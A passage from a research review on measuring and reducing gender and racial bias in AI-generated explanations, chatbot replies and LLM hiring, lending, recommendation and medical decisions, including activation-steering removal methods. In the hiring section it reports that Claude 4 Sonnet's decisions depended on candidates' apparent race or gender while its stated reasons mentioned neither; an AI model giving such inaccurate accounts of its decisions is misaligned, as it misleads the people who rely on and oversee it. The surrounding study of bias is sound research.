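Sampling more texts would settle the matter, because the floor falls to $0.16\,\sigma$ with 50 per version. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) put real questions from online forums to several language models 50 times with a male attribution and 50 times with a female one. On average, the answers for men and women contained about the same amount of information, measured by their entropy and the richness of their vocabulary. The share of individual questions with a significant difference ranged from 1% to 38%, depending on the model and the subject. Chance would produce about 5%. At the upper end of that range, a model can treat the sexes differently on many questions even though the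 average difference is close to zero.

### The cost in text quality

Wang and colleagues measured quality mainly by comparing each generated text with the user's actual review. BERTScore, which compares meaning, hardly changed with COFFEE. For games, it was 14.14 for RAW and 14.12 for COFFEE, but 12.84 for ADV and 9.55 for BT. For films, COFFEE scored slightly higher than RAW (20.13 against 19.93).

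Scores for exact wording fell more. For games, ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 5.37 to 3.98. For films, COFFEE-NT lowered BLEU, which measures overlap in phrases of up to four words, from 2.20 to 1.39. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For example, if a woman writes brief reviews and the generator now gives her detailed texts, they will resemble her own reviews less.

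Another drawback is easy to miss because the paper reports average feature coverage only for men and women combined. Combining that average with the disparity gives an estimate for each group. The estimates below assume that each group received half of the texts and that men's texts remained more detailed.

| | Games: men | Games: women | Films: men | Films: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | 7.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
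| ATTR | 6.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| COFFEE | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Compared with the untreated generator, men lost about 0.4 features in both cases and women gained about 0.1, so the gap closed mostly because men got less. The loss came from the first stage, where coverage fell for both groups. The second stage raised women's coverage without lowering men's. An uneven split between men and women would shift these numbers, but a developer who wants women to get more information should check the group averages as well as the gap.

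### Human ratings

To test whether readers notice, Wang and colleagues recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each questionnaire showed the title of a recommended film and two texts, one for the real user and one for a counterfactual user of the other gender. Raters scored both texts from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on three qualities. Wang and colleagues collected 150 valid questionnaires each for RAW and COFFEE.

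| | Gap, RAW | Gap, COFFEE | Average score, RAW | Average score, COFFEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.85 | 0.57 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| Detailed | 0.82 | 0.64 | 2.52 | 2.38 |
| Helpful | 0.89 | 0.58 | 2.59 | 2.56 |

All three gaps became significantly smaller, and the average scores changed little, apart from a small drop in the score for detail. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that equalising a count of features benefits readers.

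However, the paper doesn't explain how RAW wrote a text for a counterfactual user. RAW has no attribute token, which is why the paper leaves its counterfactual measures blank everywhere else. If the raters saw texts from ATTR instead, the comparison is between COFFEE's two stages. If RAW wrote two texts from the same input, its gap of 0.85 is entirely due to chance and doesn't reflect gender.

Chance matters more here than in the automatic tests because each version has only one text. The gap expected from chance alone is then about $1.13\,\sigma$, so a standard deviation of half a point among ratings of equivalent texts would be enough to produce COFFEE's gap of 0.57.

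The numbers also don't quite fit the description. RAW's unrounded gap in informativeness is 0.8476, which cannot be the average of 150 whole-number differences. All three of RAW's gaps do fit 105 questionnaires (89/105, 86/105 and 93/105). Wang and colleagues may have left some questionnaires out or averaged them in another way.

Wang and colleagues also used the ratings to justify their choice of Q. They applied the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether texts with different ratings also differ in feature coverage. Its statistic, $H$, was between 24 and 46 for the three qualities, and they treat any value above one as a strong correlation. But $H$ grows with the number of texts, so a high value is mainly evidence that a link exists. If the test used all 600 rated texts, the ratings would account for only about 4–8% of the variation in the ranking by feature coverage, and most of what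 makes a text seem helpful would have to come from factors other than feature coverage.

### A reduction of 77%

Wang and colleagues also report that raising the weight of the fairness penalty from 0 to 0.5 reduced the individual gap for films by about 77%, while BERTScore fell by only 3%. These figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. They give the starting gap as 12.42, but ATTR's individual gap in feature coverage was 1.47 for films and never above 2.68 with PETER. They give the starting BERTScore as 14.08, which is ATTR's score for games; its score for films was 19.72.

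The 77% figure probably describes text length for games. With NRT, the individual gap in length for games was 15.54, which is the right size, and the paper's first version gave length a larger role. If the figure does describe length, it doesn't show how well COFFEE equalises feature coverage. In the main results, at a weight of 0.2, the reductions are 53% for games and 23% for films.

### Later evidence on explanations

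The final version, which Wang and colleagues published in December 2023, links to the data but not to code for COFFEE. There seems to be no independent replication. Even Islam, who also studies fairness in personalised text, doesn't mention COFFEE when reviewing earlier work.

Other studies suggest that the gender gap in machine-written explanations doesn't always have the same direction. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations* (2023) compared the length of explanations for male and female users of a film site. All five language models wrote more for women on average. The difference was 6.3 words for LLaMA (85.3 against 79.0) and 1.0 for GPT-4. These averages compare different people, so they don't show the effect of swapping a user's gender, but they are evidence that women don't always get the shorter text.

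The closest recent work on feature coverage, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), concerns higher-stakes decisions. The researchers had five language models explain to people why a statistical model had turned them down for credit, a promotion or law school, or assigned them to remedial classes. The prompt listed the three features that most influenced the decision and the rest of the person's profile. The researchers disclosed, withheld or swapped protected attributes in the prompt and counted which features the explanations mentioned.

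For rejected law school applicants who weren't white, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 28.0% of the less important features when race was withheld and 14.7% when it was disclosed. There were three such features, so this is a loss of about 0.4 features per text. The gap between men and women in the untreated film generator was similar in size but had a different cause. Claude often added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part in the decision, which left less room for the explanation within the 250-word limit. It added the disclaimer for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell from 38% to 10%.

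Their results also show that counting the features mentioned in an explanation can miss false statements about them. In explanations of denied promotions, GPT-4o mini correctly described the direction of the most important feature's effect for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The model tended to present one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage when it had counted in the employee's favour, and more women than men had experience in that range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no such disparities in accuracy. Swapping the gender label wouldn't reveal this problem, because the error depends on work experience.

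COFFEE's Q does not check accuracy either. An early version trained to equalise length expanded Noemi's text about the game controller from three words to three sentences, one of which praised "the feel of the box".

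## Measured effects in dialogue systems and large language models

A chatbot can treat people unfairly even when it is only talking about them. In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (2020), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot on Twitter conversations and sent it 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in words like "he" and "she". It wrote offensive replies to 17.5% of the messages about men and 22.3% of those about women.

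### Keeping some gender information and removing the rest

Making the two replies identical would close this gap, but a reply about a woman can reasonably contain a word like "actress". Liu and colleagues wanted to keep such words and remove only insults, strong sentiment, and words about careers or family that the chatbot used more for one sex.

They had an autoencoder learn the difference from filtered data. They collected messages with words for only one sex and discarded any that were offensive, strongly positive or negative, or about careers or family. Whatever reveals gender in the remaining 288,255 Twitter messages should be acceptable. The autoencoder turns each message into a gender vector of 200 numbers and a content vector of 800, and rebuilds the message from both. Four classifiers help to divide the information:

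- One predicts gender from the gender vector, and another predicts the message's words from the content vector. Training helps both to succeed.
- One predicts gender from the content vector, and another predicts the words from the gender vector. Training is meant to make both as uncertain as possible. (The printed formula would make them more certain, which is presumably a misprint.)

Since the gender vector is trained only on acceptable gender words, an insult should end up in the content vector. The separation was incomplete. A new linear classifier predicted gender with 97.1% accuracy from the gender vector and 68.0% from the content vector. Liu and colleagues call 68.0% slightly better than guessing, but it is 18 points above chance if the data contain equal numbers of messages about men and women. A nonlinear classifier might predict gender from the content vector more accurately.

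To train the chatbot, they passed its replies through the finished autoencoder. The loss is low when one classifier can tell from a reply's gender vector whether the conversation is about a man or a woman, and another can't tell from its content vector. The method therefore removes one kind of gender information and never swaps a vector. The test measures open text:

| Twitter replies | Original, about men | Original, about women | Trained, about men | Trained, about women |
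|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 17.5% | 22.3% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Positive | 12.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Negative | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Family words per reply | 0.032 | 0.150 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

All the gaps shrank, and only the gap in positive replies remained statistically significant. But training continued until the chatbot passed the same kind of fairness test, which made a good result likely. The gap in positive replies narrowed mostly because messages about men got far fewer positive replies than before.

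The simpler alternatives did worse. Training on an added copy of the data with the gender words swapped widened the gap in offensive replies on Reddit from 6.0 to 14.6 points. Pulling the vectors of words like "he" and "she" together closed every gap, but the chatbot then wrote almost the same reply to the male and female versions of a message, and 48% of its Reddit replies were offensive.

Liu and colleagues' method did little harm to quality by automatic measures. On Twitter, single-word overlap with human replies rose from 7.4 to 7.7, overlap in longer phrases fell slightly, and the replies became more varied. The study has no human ratings, and its examples are less encouraging. When a message said that a poor boy was sick, the trained chatbot replied, "He is a very handsome man." When the message was about a girl, the reply began, "I love her and she is a beautiful woman". Both replies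 ignore the illness. The training encouraged these remarks because the autoencoder treats "handsome" and "beautiful" as acceptable gender information.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

More recent studies usually intervene in a language model trained by others. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs for IT jobs, varied the names and pronouns, and asked for a single yes or no on whether to interview the candidate.

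Their method removes the attribute by moving every activation to a neutral midpoint. Let $u$ be the direction that separates the two groups' mean activations, and $b$ the midpoint between the groups along it. Each activation $v$ becomes

$$v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u$$

In the earlier one-dimensional example, with group means of 2 and −1, every activation would become 0.5. Karvonen and Marks made this change for race and gender at every layer and word. They learned the directions from invented scenarios, so using them on the CVs also tested whether they worked on unfamiliar text.

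With a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the average racial gap was at most two points in the four open models. When Karvonen and Marks kept the instruction but added a company name, job locations and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page, all four models favoured Black candidates. The table shows interview rates averaged over four versions of the instruction, and the effect of the removal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

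| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.1 |

The removal reduced every average racial gap to less than one point. Gender gaps were mostly smaller to begin with and also fell on average, but with one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B's gap in favor of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points.

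The gaps closed in different ways. Mistral selected Black candidates for interviews less often, while Gemma-3 12B selected many more candidates of both races. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But if the intervention had changed only the information about race and gender available to Gemma-3 12B, I would expect the new interview rate to be near the old rates for the two races, not well above both. The intervention's directions probably also carry other information relevant to hiring.

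Removing the directions also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. It changed Mistral's 7.6-point preference for alumni of historically Black colleges to a 1.0-point preference for alumni of other colleges, although the directions came from texts that signalled race through names. This is good evidence that the directions capture more than particular names.

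Instructions were less dependable. Adding the Meta description also produced racial gaps of 6–9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 CVs depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it mentioned neither when asked for its reasons. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports the same preferences across many models, along with a penalty for disabled candidates, and links them to shifts in internal representations during alignment training.

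If the attribute is in a removable part of the input, deleting that part may be enough. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women in a Japanese setting even when told to disregard name and gender, but deleting the name removed nearly all of the effect. Deletion also provides a baseline for judging instructions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructions mostly reduced race and gender bias but moved the models' answers further from those they gave without the race and gender information. A smaller gap between groups therefore doesn't mean that a model decides as it would without that information.

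### Checking an internal swap against a real one

When a name is the only sign of race, researchers can compare swapping the model's internal representation of race with changing the name. Nguyen and Tan (2025) made this comparison for university admissions and hiring in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, again with a single yes-or-no outcome. Their main model, Gemma 2B, favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, so the direction of bias isn't the same in all models.

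They searched for a part of the activation, called a subspace, that carries race. If $P$ keeps only this part and $P^{\perp}$ keeps everything else, the swapped activation is

$$h' = P^{\perp} h_{target} + P\, h_{source}$$

where the source is an applicant with a different name. Training adjusts the subspace until the swap changes decisions in the same way as giving the target applicant the source's name. The best subspaces matched the decision after a real name change in 74–85% of cases. With only two possible answers, random guessing would match half the time, so the swap is informative but often wrong about individuals.

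Nguyen and Tan also removed the attribute by replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over a batch of applicants. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37–57%. Several anti-bias instructions brought the measured bias to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every applicant. The subspace from admissions also helped reduce bias in hiring, but it could fail when the prompt's format changed, so it isn't a general representation of race.

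### Removing implicit cues from film recommendations

The film experiment by Yan and colleagues also tested removing the attribute, using conversations that contain only hints about who the user is. A list of five films is open text, but much more restricted than advice or an explanation.

GPT-4o wrote 50 matched conversations for each of nine groups: three races, two genders and four age groups. Each conversation contained five cues and had a neutral version that covered the same topics without them. Yan and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the plot summaries of the films listed for the cued and neutral conversations. They also calculated the share of films in the cued list that GPT-4o classed as associated with the group, and subtracted the same share in the neutral list.

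They also measured how much the cues changed the model's activations just before it answered:

$$s = \frac{|h_{cued} - h_{neutral}|}{|h_{request}|}$$

Here $h_{request}$ is the activation when the model receives only the final request. They averaged $s$ over the ten layers that most strongly transmitted the effect of the cues. To find these layers, they copied activations from the cued conversation into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved towards those of the cued conversation.

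Larger changes in activation generally went with larger changes in the recommendations. For cues suggesting a Black user, the correlation between $s$ and the share of associated films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across the five models, and for cues suggesting a child it ranged from 0.48 to 0.80. The highest correlation, 0.87, was between $s$ and plot distance for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. For White cues, which hardly changed the recommendations, the correlation with plot distance was at most 0.34.

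These correlations don't establish that the models infer the user's group. A question about playground games makes children's films more relevant whoever asks it, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the group.

In conversations with cues for two attributes, the combined change in activation was roughly a weighted sum of the changes from two matching conversations, each with cues for only one attribute. This sum reconstructed the combined change with an average score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.10 when the two changes came from a different conversation about the same groups. Much of a cue's effect is therefore specific to the conversation, and a vector shared by a whole group can't capture it. The recommendations in the two-attribute conversations shifted by 28–38% less than the sum of the two separate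 shifts.

For the removal experiment, Yan and colleagues averaged the changes over conversations to get one direction $v$ of length 1 per attribute, and took out any overlap with the other attribute's direction. They then changed the activations in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this deletes the part of the activation along $v$. But most of the strongest results use $\alpha = 4$ or $5$, which reverses the sign of that part and enlarges it. At $\alpha = 5$, a value of 2 becomes −8. This is closer to pushing the model away from the group than to removing the attribute.

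The table shows changes in the share of associated films, where −0.2 means one fewer associated film in a list of five. The best strength is the one that most reduced the share for the targeted attribute.

| Model | Cues in the conversation | Attribute removed | Its share, $\alpha = 1$ | Its share, best strength | Other attribute's share, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Race and gender | Gender | −0.009 | −0.169 | +0.004 |
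| Mistral | Gender and age | Gender | −0.005 | −0.039 | −0.003 |
| Llama | Race and gender | Race | −0.017 | −0.030 | +0.002 |
| Qwen | Race and age | Race | −0.059 | −0.130 | −0.104 |

The first three rows are the only clear successes at removing one attribute without disturbing the other. The targeted share fell significantly in seven of the 18 settings. With exact removal, it fell significantly in only three, by at most 0.3 films per list. Sometimes the method affected the wrong attribute. In Llama's conversations with gender and age cues, removing age reduced the share of gender-associated films but left the share of age-associated films unchanged.

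Yan and colleagues report that in Qwen, removal changed plot distance 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics. However, at $\alpha = 5$, random pushes of matching size also changed the plots, so part of this effect isn't specific to the attribute. In four settings with Llama, the instruction lowered the share of associated films by 0.054 to 0.076, while removal didn't lower it.

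Removal had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on 500 MMLU questions fell by at most 0.6 points at $\alpha = 1$ and 2.8 points at $\alpha = 5$. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could still recover the attribute afterwards. They also warn that suppressing signs that a user is a child could make the recommendations less suitable for children.

### Equal decisions from unequal activations

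A model's activations can differ between groups even when its decisions don't. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had Gemma-3 12B approve or deny mortgage applications in 1,500 pairs. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of White or Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one.

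Tripathy and Buckmann then moved the activations of one group towards the other by adding a multiple of the average difference $\mu$ between them:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha\mu$$

Steering with $\alpha = 1$ is mean matching, a simple attribute swap. The experiments used values from 5 to 40. At 40, steering in some middle layers turned almost all of the 32 approved White applications tested into denials. Similar steering had little effect on the other three combinations of group and original decision. In Qwen2.5-14B, applications with Black names were more sensitive. Llama-3.1-8B stopped giving reliable answers at the layers where steering had an effect.

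Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment shows that someone could use the racial difference to change the model's decisions, but not that the difference ordinarily changes them. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that a fair output can hide a bias that matters for decisions. Changing the name is the real counterfactual in this test, and it changed the decision in only 1.5% of pairs, about equally often in each direction. A push 40 times as large as the average effect of a name may produce activations that would not occur in any application.

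It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on race and how much on the size of the push. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. But these differences were also smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. The one-sided results are better evidence that the direction matters. Size may also explain why a difference taken from layer 46 worked better in layer 24 than layer 24's own difference, since the one from layer 46 was much larger.

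In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a similar pattern in models' internal estimates of a user's expertise. Gender, race and socioeconomic status affected the estimate even when the outputs showed no gap, and steering the estimate changed both answers to questions and hiring decisions.

Steering can also aim to reduce counterfactual unfairness. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) present MICF, which pushes activations away from race, as suitable for any transformer. They tested it only on single predictions from tabular data, about urinary tract infections in children and reoffending by defendants, so there is no evidence yet that it works for text. The average effect of changing a person's race fell in seven of eight settings and rose in the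 other. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

### Adding and removing a feature in medical text

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) tested adding and removing an attribute. Ahsan and Wallace used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given word. From about 16,000 features, they chose the one whose values on hospital notes best predicted that a patient was Black.

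In the first test, Gemma-2 9B read a patient's notes and answered yes or no when asked whether the patient might become belligerent. Strengthening the chosen feature raised the share of yes answers by 80 percentage points, while strengthening a feature for White patients raised it by 9. This is strong evidence that the feature affects the answer, but weaker evidence that race alone does, because the feature was also active on mentions of cocaine and prison.

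In a second test, on open text, Ahsan and Wallace had Gemma-2 2B write 500 short descriptions of patients with cocaine abuse, and 88% of these patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the share to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. These percentages measure only the race of the invented patients, not how the model describes them. Removal was less successful when the models had to assess risks from real patients' notes.
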